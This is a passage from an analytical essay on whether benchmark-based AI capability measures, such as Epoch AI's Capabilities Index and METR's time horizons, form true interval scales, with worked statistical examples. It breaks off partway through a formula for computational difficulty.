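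More importantly, Kearns had also converted each score into log-odds, after allowing for lucky guesses, and this conversion alone made the general factor disappear. Without any information about size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%.

### Why one factor is not evidence of quantity

Converting scores to log-odds stretches the gaps between models but keeps their order on every task. Yet the conversion replaced one dominant factor with two of similar importance. If only the order of the scores is meaningful, there is no reason to prefer one result over the other.

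| | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 10 |
| Model B | 20 | 80 |
| Model C | 90 | 90 |

Both tests rank the models identically, but the scores correlate at only 0.68, and the first component explains 84% of the variance. Replacing the scores with ranks raises the correlation to 1 and the share of variance explained to 100%, so the other 16% came entirely from the spacing of the scores.

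Ordinary correlations, principal components and factor analysis all use differences from an average. Because they already treat scores as interval data, they cannot provide evidence that the intervals are meaningful. An attribute that has only an order could still produce a single large factor if the scores happened to rise together roughly linearly.

A single attribute can also produce several factors. Scores on an easy benchmark rise early and then level off, while scores on a hard one stay low and rise late. Two easy benchmarks will therefore resemble each other more than either resembles a hard one, even if all of them depend on the same ability. Psychometricians call the resulting dimensions difficulty factors. After removing the first component, Krakauer found that MATH (competition mathematics) grouped with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K (school arithmetic) with HumanEval (short programming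 problems). Krakauer describes these pairs as reasoning and execution, but they also separate harder benchmarks from easier ones.

Epoch AI uses rank correlations to avoid the problem of spacing and reports a median of 0.73 between benchmarks. It cautions that benchmarks covering models from many years will tend to correlate, since a model from 2019 ranks below one from 2025 on almost any benchmark. Even if every rank correlation were 1, that would show only that the models had a single order.

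### A shared cause, overlapping skills or shared training

Spearman explained the positive manifold by a shared cause. For language models, that cause might be a general ability to learn patterns or draw inferences, which training improves and every task uses. This explanation is the most favourable to the quantity hypothesis because it supplies a single attribute that might have equal steps. But that attribute could also have an order without equal steps.

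The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that overlapping skills could produce the same correlations. If there were 1,000 unrelated skills and each test used a random half of them, any two tests would share about 250 of their 500 skills and correlate at about 0.5, without any general ability. If each test used 73% of the skills, the average correlation would be 0.73, as in Ilić and Gignac's data. Two models could then have the same general score while being good at quite different things.

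Scores on different benchmarks may also correlate because of how companies make language models. Krakauer points out that developers train on overlapping internet text and work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham distinguishes two worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, improving one underlying ability improves everything. In the "contingent" world, developers work separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all.

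The ECI assumes that a single number is enough to describe a model's capability, and Burnham looked in its underlying data for differences that such a number would miss. The first component accounted for about half the variance. A second, of borderline significance, gave positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models highest on this second component were all Claude models, and the lowest was GPT-5. Burnham takes this as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and similar practical tasks, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be an unusual task that no developer had trained for, but outsiders do not know what the training data contained.

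Researchers could also look for a shared cause inside the models. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) reports that studies of models' internal workings have mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition. Freiesleben recommends defining a capability by its relations to other capabilities and to test results, without claiming that it is a cause inside the model. This may be a sensible way to define "reasoning", but correlations would still not show that reasoning comes in equal steps.

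### Mokken scaling: an order without intervals

Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, explains that average scores on a test form only an ordinal scale, and prefers item response models because they put ability on an interval scale. But as we saw with the Rasch model, those intervals depend on an assumed curve. Mokken scaling, which the Dutch political scientist Robert Mokken published in 1971, does without the curve. It assumes that:

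- one latent trait lies behind all the answers;
- among test-takers with the same amount of the trait, success on one item does not help to predict success on another;
- the chance of success on an item never falls as the trait increases.

The chance of success may rise slowly or suddenly, and differently for each item. For right-or-wrong items, these assumptions are enough to justify ranking test-takers by their total scores, apart from random error. They don't determine the size of the intervals between test-takers, because all three would still hold if one stretched any part of the trait's scale. A stricter version also requires the items to have the same order of difficulty for everyone. In conjoint measurement terms, this version assumes independence but not double cancellation.

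To check whether items form such a scale, analysts count how often a test-taker solves a harder item but fails an easier one. Suppose 80 of 100 models solve an easy item and 40 solve a hard one. If the items were unrelated, we would expect 8 models (20% of the 40) to solve only the hard one. If only 2 do, the scalability coefficient is H = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. H is 1 when there are no such cases and 0 when there are as many as chance would produce. By convention, a scale needs an H of at least 0.3. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) uses similar coefficients to find faulty benchmark questions. Like a correlation, H increases when test-takers differ widely, so a sample that mixed models from 2019 with current ones could make almost any set of tasks look like a scale.

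Mokken scaling fails if the ranking of models changes from one domain to another. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks would put about 20% of pairs of models in opposite orders within a category, and about 25% across categories. Many of these reversals may be noise between models of similar ability, and the small difference between the percentages suggests that most have little to do with the domain. But if some reversals persisted no matter how often the tests were repeated, general capability would not put those models in any order.

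Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) observe in *On the Measure of a Model* that a model that does better on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, does not necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. They propose evaluating models by generality, defined as expected performance over a specified distribution of tasks, without assuming any latent trait. This average always exists, but the ranking it gives can depend on the distribution. Suppose Model A scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in office work, while Model B scores 65 and 70. A leads by 70 to 67.5 if both domains count equally, but B leads by 68.3 to 66.7 if office work counts twice as much.

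## Capability indexes fitted to benchmark scores

Benchmarks often become too easy for new models within a year or two, so models of different ages rarely share many tests. The ECI is meant to put them on one scale by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, from whatever scores exist. Ho, Denain and colleagues developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Three of the five authors worked at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the research, though Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as Epoch AI's independent product.

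### From scores to a scale

The formula is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The formula modifies the Rasch model by letting benchmarks differ in slope and by predicting the average score on a whole benchmark instead of the chance of a right answer to one question.

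Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 points on the published scale. They are ARC-AGI, the set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
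| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model must gain about 35 points on a capability index to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to capability near that level and insensitive elsewhere. A benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty covers a wider range of capability, but it has fewer questions at each level, so its results are noisier.

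Allowing slopes to differ violates independence, as Brogden pointed out. WeirdML is easier than ARC-AGI for a model at 140 but harder for a model at 150. One ECI point multiplies the odds of success by 1.08 on WeirdML and by 1.23 on ARC-AGI, whereas the Rasch model requires the same factor for both. A fit with different slopes implies only that two steps in capability that raise the log-odds equally on one benchmark also raise them equally on every other. For example, the steps from 140 to 145 and from 145 to 150 each add 0.4 to the log-odds on WeirdML and 1.05 on ARC-AGI.

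Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Even after they dropped every model with three or fewer scores, four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. The method works around these gaps by using models that took more than one test. If a few models took both an old benchmark and a new one, we can use their scores to estimate how much harder the new one is, and then compare models that have no test in common. The fitting procedure searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the sum of squared errors between predicted and real scores, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values.

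Many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes fit the scores equally well. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the two. So does dividing every capability and difficulty by some number and multiplying every slope by it. Ho and colleagues therefore set the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 scored 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the published index, so one unit on the original scale equals about 24 index points.

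The index has since grown, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. Epoch AI rescales benchmarks that have known faults or on which a model could score well by guessing. It found errors in 43% of the problems in the main tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics. It has also replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for each model's capability. In a table from the summer of 2026, Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. The width of that interval equals nearly six months of progress at the recent rate. The interval accounts for noisy and missing scores but assumes the formula is correct.

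Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do, and that they assumed one for simplicity. They also point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight, even though no model's answers would have changed. Whoever chooses the benchmarks therefore still affects how much each domain counts, without setting the weights directly, by including, say, five mathematics tests and one writing test.

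### How the curve sets the intervals

The index looks like an interval scale only because the formula specifies the link function σ in advance, which leaves just the zero and the unit to choose. The link function is the curve that turns the difference between capability and difficulty into an expected score.

Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve for its shape rather than from a theory of capability. They supposed that scores rise roughly in a straight line with capability until a benchmark becomes too easy, and they expected the line to bend smoothly at the ends. They also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about as well, with an R² (the share of the variation in scores that a model explains) of 0.868 against 0.864 for the logistic curve. The logistic curve did better by 18 points on AIC and BIC, two other measures of fit. By the usual rules of thumb that would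 be strong evidence, but those rules assume that the 1,324 scores are independent, and scores that share a model or a benchmark are unlikely to be.

How much capability a given rise in score represents depends on which curve relates the two. Suppose one model raises the record on a benchmark from 50% to 57%, and a later one raises it from 88% to 95%. Under the straight line, both gains represent the same increase in capability. Under the logistic curve, the log-odds rise from 0 to 0.28 for the first model and from 1.99 to 2.94 for the second, so the later gain is about 3.4 times the earlier one. On WeirdML, the logistic curve would put the gains at 3.5 and 11.9 ECI points.

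| Assumed link function | Gain from 88% to 95%, if the gain from 50% to 57% counts as 1 |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.0 |
| Lopsided curve that approaches 100% quickly, 1 − exp(−e^x) | 1.8 |
| Cumulative normal curve | 2.7 |
| Logistic curve | 3.4 |
| Lopsided curve that approaches 100% slowly, exp(−e^−x) | 4.4 |

All five curves rise steadily, so all five give the same order, with each record-holder better than the one before. Only scores near the ends of a benchmark's range could distinguish between the curves, because the curves differ most there. Those scores are also the least trustworthy, since a model at 95% may have failed only on questions with mistakes in the answer key. Better data can sometimes settle which curve to use. Lewis points out that chess organisations replaced the normal curve with the logistic one in their ratings because the logistic curve predicted more accurately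 how often weak players beat strong ones.

The choice among these curves matters most for small gaps between models. Lewis, otherwise a severe critic of the index, expects the broad trend to look much the same under any reasonable curve. Over a long period, models pass through the full score range of many benchmarks, and the errors within each range partly cancel.

But the comparison with a ruler assumes that all benchmarks share the same curve relating capability to score. A reader of Lewis's essay distinguished this assumption from that of a particular curve, and the assumption of a shared curve is much more important. If the curves differ only in difficulty and slope, benchmarks with overlapping ranges constrain each other, and enough accurate data could reveal the curve's shape. If the shape can vary between benchmarks, one could stretch any part of the capability scale and adjust the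 curves to match without changing any predicted score. The capability scores would then give only an order, as in Mokken scaling. Lewis sees no reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all have the same relation to general capability.

### Claims about the pace of progress

Some reports about the index depend only on how it ranks models. For example, Bogaart and colleagues wrote in July 2026 about GPT-4's record run at the top. In Epoch AI's table, no model overtook GPT-4 from its release in March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus was released in February 2024. Noise could change the length of that run because the two models are only 0.3 points apart, but changing the spacing of the scale could not, because the ranking would stay the same.

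Estimates of the rate of progress need confidence intervals. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year from 2023, or about 13 points on the published scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units. Epoch AI later reported a steady gain of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models not trained to do this gained 6 points a year.

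Epoch AI also reports that the pace of progress nearly doubled in 2024. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that had set a record, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, with the slope rising from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, a factor of 1.85. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the data and reran the analysis, 90% of the estimates of this factor fell between 1.3 and 3.1, and the date of the bend ranged from March 2023 to August 2024. They did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential curve, which would mean that progress had been speeding up all along.

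Ho and colleagues had found a similar factor of 1.95. They also tested their method on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, which other evidence should then confirm. The simulations tested the effects of noise and could not show what happens if the scale itself is uneven.

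Two mathematics benchmarks show how that might matter. GSM8K has school arithmetic problems, and OTIS Mock AIME has competition problems. These are some of the results that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 95.0 | 7% | – |
| LLaMA-65B | 111.7 | 54% | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 127.6 | – | 7% |
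| o1-mini (high) | 136.8 | – | 47% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 149.6 | – | 91% |

GSM8K separates models well up to about 126 on the index, and OTIS Mock AIME does so from about 128. The record was between these values when progress apparently accelerated. If each point below 127 represented 1.85 times as much capability as each point above it, the acceleration would disappear. On an index rescaled to reflect this, GSM8K's range from 7% to 92% would span about 57 points instead of 31, but its curve would keep the same shape and fit its scores just as well. The curve for OTIS Mock AIME, which lies almost entirely above 127, would also fit as well as before. We therefore cannot determine from these two benchmarks whether progress accelerated.

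Only benchmarks with middling scores on both sides of 127 can do that. Stretching one half of the scale would put a kink in their curves that the data might contradict. The index does contain benchmarks that help connect the two halves, so the acceleration is not just an artifact of where two tests meet. But its size depends on only some of the scores, and on the assumption that those benchmarks' curves have the standard shape.

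The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raises the same problem. When Ho and colleagues added models from before 2023, an early version of GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61. The score rose by 0.99 units from GPT-4 to GPT-5 but by only 0.61 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found GPT-4 the more impressive advance. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later change less noticeable, or that the sparse early data distorted the fit. Lewis's simpler explanation is that the intervals come from the assumed curve, so nobody should expect them to match how impressive the models seemed.

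Replacing the three scores with their logarithms makes the steps almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.48. Replacing each score x with −1/x makes GPT-4's step the larger one, at 0.37 against 0.23. Both changes keep the models in the same order but would change the shape of the benchmarks' curves. The data could therefore provide evidence against them in principle, but Ho and colleagues had only about 100 scores from before 2023. The claim that GPT-5 was the larger step depends mostly on the choice of curve.

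### Benchmarks made for current models

Lewis argues that AI capability has "no good y-axis", meaning no vertical scale on which equal distances stand for equal amounts of capability. As evidence, he notes that models' ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks on the ECI, so a chart of progress looks much the same if it ignores the distances between scores and plots only the ranks.

Ranks, counted up from the weakest model, would be a poor measure of progress. The top rank would rise by one if a company released a much better model all at once, but by a hundred if it reached the same model through a hundred small releases. So a chart can look convincing even when its vertical scale depends on how often companies release models.

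Still, the correlation is not evidence against the index, as Lewis accepts. Height is a quantity, and in a large group of people whose heights are normally distributed, height and rank in height correlate at 0.98. We would likewise expect a figure of 0.97 if capability were a quantity and the models were spread along it without large gaps. The correlation shows only that we cannot confirm the intervals from a smooth-looking chart.

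Lewis thinks a more serious problem is that benchmarks change along with the models they measure, because people design them to distinguish current models from one another and from those expected soon. Suppose the best models took two years to climb from 20% to 80% on an old benchmark and one year to do so on a new one. They may have improved twice as fast, or the new benchmark may cover half as much of the capability scale. The fit can separate these explanations by using models that took both tests, but only if the two benchmarks have curves of the same shape.

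Lewis ran Epoch AI's public code and found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. When he removed the penalty on extreme values, the ratio rose to about 2. Many of the new benchmarks tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. If such tests make up more of the index as difficulty rises, its measure of general capability will shift towards reasoning, and reasoning models will appear to pull ahead of the old trend. The acceleration of 2024 might then partly reflect a change in the tests.

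Lewis applies this explanation to three other series that Epoch AI had examined. Scores on WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, did not accelerate, but a set of mathematics benchmarks and METR's time horizon did. He argues that these two also join easier tests with shallow slopes to harder tests with steep ones, so they could share the distortion and would not be independent confirmation.

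This explanation is plausible, but Lewis presents it as far from conclusive, for good reasons. The new benchmarks may simply have steeper slopes, which the formula already allows for. Older benchmarks may seem to have shallow slopes because most of the data come from recent models, which score near the maximum on those benchmarks, where there is little information about the slope. Reasoning may also really be a larger part of what matters at higher levels of capability, in which case an index that gave it more weight would measure capability correctly.

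Educational testing has a close parallel in vertical scaling, which joins easy tests for young pupils to harder tests for older ones so that testers can follow children from one school year to the next. Lewis notes that different ways of joining the tests give different answers about whether children's progress speeds up or slows down with age, and that there is little evidence to show which is right. These testers often have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, whereas the ECI has a few dozen benchmarks, each reduced to one average, and a few hundred models, most of which were run on only a minority of the benchmarks.

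The reader who asked about shared curves also suggested testing the acceleration by refitting the index with other link functions, scoring each model using only benchmarks that existed before it, or letting a benchmark's slope differ between models released before and after it. Lewis expects the acceleration to remain under other link functions and to shrink only mildly when models are scored on older benchmarks. He would treat a failure as strong evidence against the acceleration but a success as weak evidence for it, because the tests would not remove a distortion shared by all the benchmarks. That seems too pessimistic about the test using older benchmarks. Nobody could have designed those benchmarks around the models being scored, so if the pace still doubled, his explanation would be much weaker.

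### The case for the index

Ho and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the choice of benchmarks by randomly dropping some and refitting the index, 100 times. The median gain was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared benchmarks on which AI companies had reported results with other benchmarks, in case companies were training for the tests they advertised. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

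These results are good evidence that no small group of benchmarks produces the upward trend, but weaker evidence for equal intervals. Every refit used the logistic curve, so any error caused by that choice would appear in all of them. An average rate can also be stable while the relative sizes of particular gaps change. In Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 acceleration, the gap between LLaMA-7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 1.9 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In the table from summer 2026, which used more data, it was 1.7 times. Both figures fit within the wide uncertainty for LLaMA-7B, so they don't conflict, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

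The index also predicts benchmark scores fairly well from one number per model. It explained 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which tests working out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that different companies favour different skills. The good predictions on other benchmarks support an approximate single order of models, but they are weaker evidence about intervals, since the straight line predicts scores about as well.

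Predicting something outside the index is a harder test. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores rose nearly in a straight line with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with an R² of 0.85. The median R² for single benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. This is evidence that the scores reflect more than the peculiarities of 38 tests. It also shows slightly more than that the two scales rank models in the same order, because scales that share an order can still be related by a strongly curved line. But it does not show whether capability itself is proportional to the time horizon, to its logarithm, or to neither. Researchers cannot simply repeat the test with the current index, because METR's time horizon is now one of its 59 benchmarks.

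The intervals probably contain some information. Lewis accepts that people can roughly compare large gaps even without a proper scale. For example, the United States and North Korea clearly differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. He also grants that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the 250th power. On this view, the index can support a judgement that one very large gap exceeds a small one, but claiming that one rate of progress is 1.85 times another requires much more than that.

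Lewis doubts that a better statistical model would be enough to fix this. Suppose someone found benchmarks with equal slopes, fitted a Rasch model, and confirmed on new data that the results were additive. The index would then have real intervals, but only in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. An increase of the same size might make a model much more useful as a programmer at one level and hardly more useful at another. Ho and colleagues also warn that benchmarks often lack realism and that theirs lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

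This objection combines two problems. A quantity need not have proportional effects. Ten degrees of warming can melt a block of ice or do almost nothing to it, depending on its starting temperature, yet temperature is still a quantity. Epoch AI likewise says that other things people care about may not be linear in the ECI. The narrow choice of tasks is the more serious problem, because an additive scale built on mathematics and programming tests would be evidence only about mathematics and programming. Extending it to general capability would require showing that the same steps remained equal on other kinds of tasks.

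## Scales tied to time, wins or computation

The size of a step on the ECI depends on an assumed curve. Other measures use units already accepted as equal, such as minutes of work, odds of winning a game, or bits of computation. These units measure capability in equal steps only if equal differences in them correspond to equal differences in capability. A model that can do twenty-minute tasks, for example, isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that can only do ten-minute tasks.

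### Minutes of human work

METR grades a task by how long people take to do it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the 228 tasks that METR used until the middle of 2026, mostly in software engineering and scored automatically. Skilled professionals made about four attempts at each, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each AI agent then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits the formula

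ln[p / (1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t,

where t is the human time, p is the agent's chance of success, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β). With t in minutes, an agent with α = 6 and β = 1 has a horizon of 64 minutes. The formula gives it a 73% chance on 32-minute tasks and a 27% chance on 128-minute ones. The horizon is a level of difficulty, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

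GPT-4 has a time horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of about 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test suite had few very long tasks and the model solved nearly all of its tasks. The estimates also depend on the statistical analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its analysis in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. Since May, METR has warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

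METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities still grew exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

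### A straight line and an exponential

Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion from their capability score C, on its original scale, to the horizon in minutes:

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

They fitted it to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. It gives the following results for four of their scores.

| Model | C | Gain in C | Converted horizon (minutes) | Gain in minutes |
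|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | – | 4 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 0.37 | 15 | 11 |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 0.31 | 46 | 31 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 0.37 | 181 | 135 |

The conversion is approximate, since METR's own figure for GPT-5 is 137 minutes. GPT-5's gain over o1 equals Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain over GPT-4 in capability units but is twelve times as large in minutes. If capability rises steadily by 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows exponentially. It multiplies by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, every year and doubles about every four months.

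Conjoint measurement leaves open this choice between sums and products. In METR's formula, α/β is the additive form of an agent's ability and 2^(α/β), the horizon, is the multiplicative form. We cannot choose between them from a table of results, but the table can show whether every doubling of the horizon is an equal step.

### What a doubling is worth

Lewis objects to treating the horizon as linear in capability. He puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 at 719. If capability were proportional to these numbers, the step between the two models would have added more capability than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. This would be true wherever the scale's zero was placed. The example is uncertain, because at the bottom of its confidence interval Opus 4.6 would have gained only 25 minutes. But he finds the same problem with the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, and on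 a linear reading the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be about 30 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Lewis suggests that horizons may grow exponentially while ability grows steadily, because the time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. Psychologists commonly model completion times this way, with a more able person faster by a constant factor. Lewis allows that our impression of steady progress might be wrong instead, because we may perceive ability logarithmically, as we do brightness.

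Impressions of how much one version can improve on another cannot settle which form of the scale to use. A better reason to doubt the linear reading is that the difficulties of separate tasks do not add up as their times do. METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, even though the problems take 1,000 hours in total.

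Nguyen and Fithian tested whether equal multiples of the horizon are equal steps, using 26 AIs. They replaced log₂ t in METR's formula with a flexible curve, fitted to the data, that converts human time into difficulty for AIs. The curve was close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. The curve also predicted held-out results better than the straight line did.

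The choice of link function is unlikely to explain this finding. Weak and strong AIs have different success rates in the flat stretch, so no single rescaling of success rates would straighten the curve for all of them. Human time also leaves out much of what makes a task hard for an AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third and always fails on another third.

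Another problem with METR's formula is that each agent has its own slope β. Our agent with α = 6 and β = 1 has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. An agent with α = 3.5 and β = 0.5 has a longer 50% horizon, 128 minutes, but a shorter 80% horizon, 19 minutes. Which agent is better therefore depends on the length of the task, which violates independence. The slopes can also make a better performance look worse. When Lewis altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every short task it had failed, the model's 50% horizon fell by about 25%, because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

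Using a single slope for all agents removes most of this problem and makes the effects of agent and task length additive. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope predicted better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. This is modest evidence for additivity on software tasks, though a formula with fewer parameters often predicts better anyway.

If the people who set the times had all been half as fast, every horizon would double and the ratios between horizons would stay the same, which is only a change of unit. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But if METR's more skilled recruits tended to get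 the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the spacing between horizons would be wrong. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Odds of winning

In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength S, and A beats B with probability S_A / (S_A + S_B), so the odds that A wins are S_A / S_B. Elo ratings, used in chess, are the logarithms of these strengths, scaled so that a tenfold increase in strength adds 400 points. If A, B and C have strengths 1, 2 and 6, the odds are 2 to 1 that B beats A, 3 to 1 that C beats B, and 6 to 1 that C beats A.

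| Pairing | Odds in one game | Elo gap | Odds in a best-of-three match | Elo gap from matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B against A | 2.0 to 1 | 120 | 2.9 to 1 | 182 |
| C against B | 3.0 to 1 | 191 | 5.4 to 1 | 293 |
| C against A | 6.0 to 1 | 311 | 17.1 to 1 | 493 |

For single games, strength is a ratio scale of winning odds. A player with zero strength loses to everyone, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent. Game results can also contradict the model. The top two rows imply that C has odds of 6 to 1 against A, which means winning 86% of their games. If C won only 60% of them, no set of strengths would fit.

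Strength is still not a ratio scale of skill. B is twice as strong as A in single games but 2.9 times as strong in matches, although neither player's skill has changed. A longer contest leaves less to luck, which raises the stronger player's odds of winning. The Elo gaps are much more consistent, since all three grow by between 51% and 58% from single games to matches, almost as if only the unit had changed. C's lead over B is 1.6 times B's lead over A in both cases.

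Companies and researchers can rate language models in this way by letting users choose between two answers, or by treating test questions as opponents. The Rasch model in its e^θ form is the Bradley–Terry model with a test question as the other player. A model that scores 50% on a benchmark has odds of 1 to 1, and one that scores 33% has odds of 1 to 2, so the first is twice as strong on this scale. Lewis accepts that this is a true ratio scale for answering questions, but denies that it is one for the ability behind the answers. Even in chess, the odds of winning may not be proportional to ability. The best engines never lose to people, largely because they make no clear mistakes, and Lewis doubts that odds of a million to one would make an engine a million times better at chess.

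### Written levels of demand

Researchers can also define a task's difficulty by describing what the task demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, knowledge of particular fields, and understanding other minds. Each rubric describes levels from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above", with three example questions at each level. Predicting where someone will look for a marble that another person has secretly moved may be at level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

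The researchers measure a system's ability on one scale by plotting its success rate against the level of demand and finding where the curve falls to about one half. They did this for 15 language models on all 18 scales. Unlike an ECI score, a model's result does not depend on which other models were tested. The rubrics also separate difficulty from volume. Ten simple additions in one question are harder to get completely right than one, but they require the same level of quantitative reasoning, and a separate scale records the volume.

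These scales have a natural zero but no unit, because nothing in a written description makes the step from level 1 to level 2 equal to the step from 3 to 4. If the writers had split level 3 into two levels, every ability above it would have risen by one. Zhou and colleagues found that the demand levels predicted success on new kinds of task better than methods that relied on the question text, which is good evidence that the levels track something real. But predicting that a system with ability 2 will fail a question at level 4 requires only the order of the levels, not equal steps between them.

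### Bits of search

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, takes the difficulty of a question from the computation needed to find its answer. His C-test ONE shows the start of a sequence and asks for the next five terms. One sequence begins Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, and the rule behind it is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A small, fixed language model serves as the reference machine. The difficulty, a version of a measure that the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced in 1973, is the smallest value of

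−log₂ P(hint) + log₂(number of tokens)

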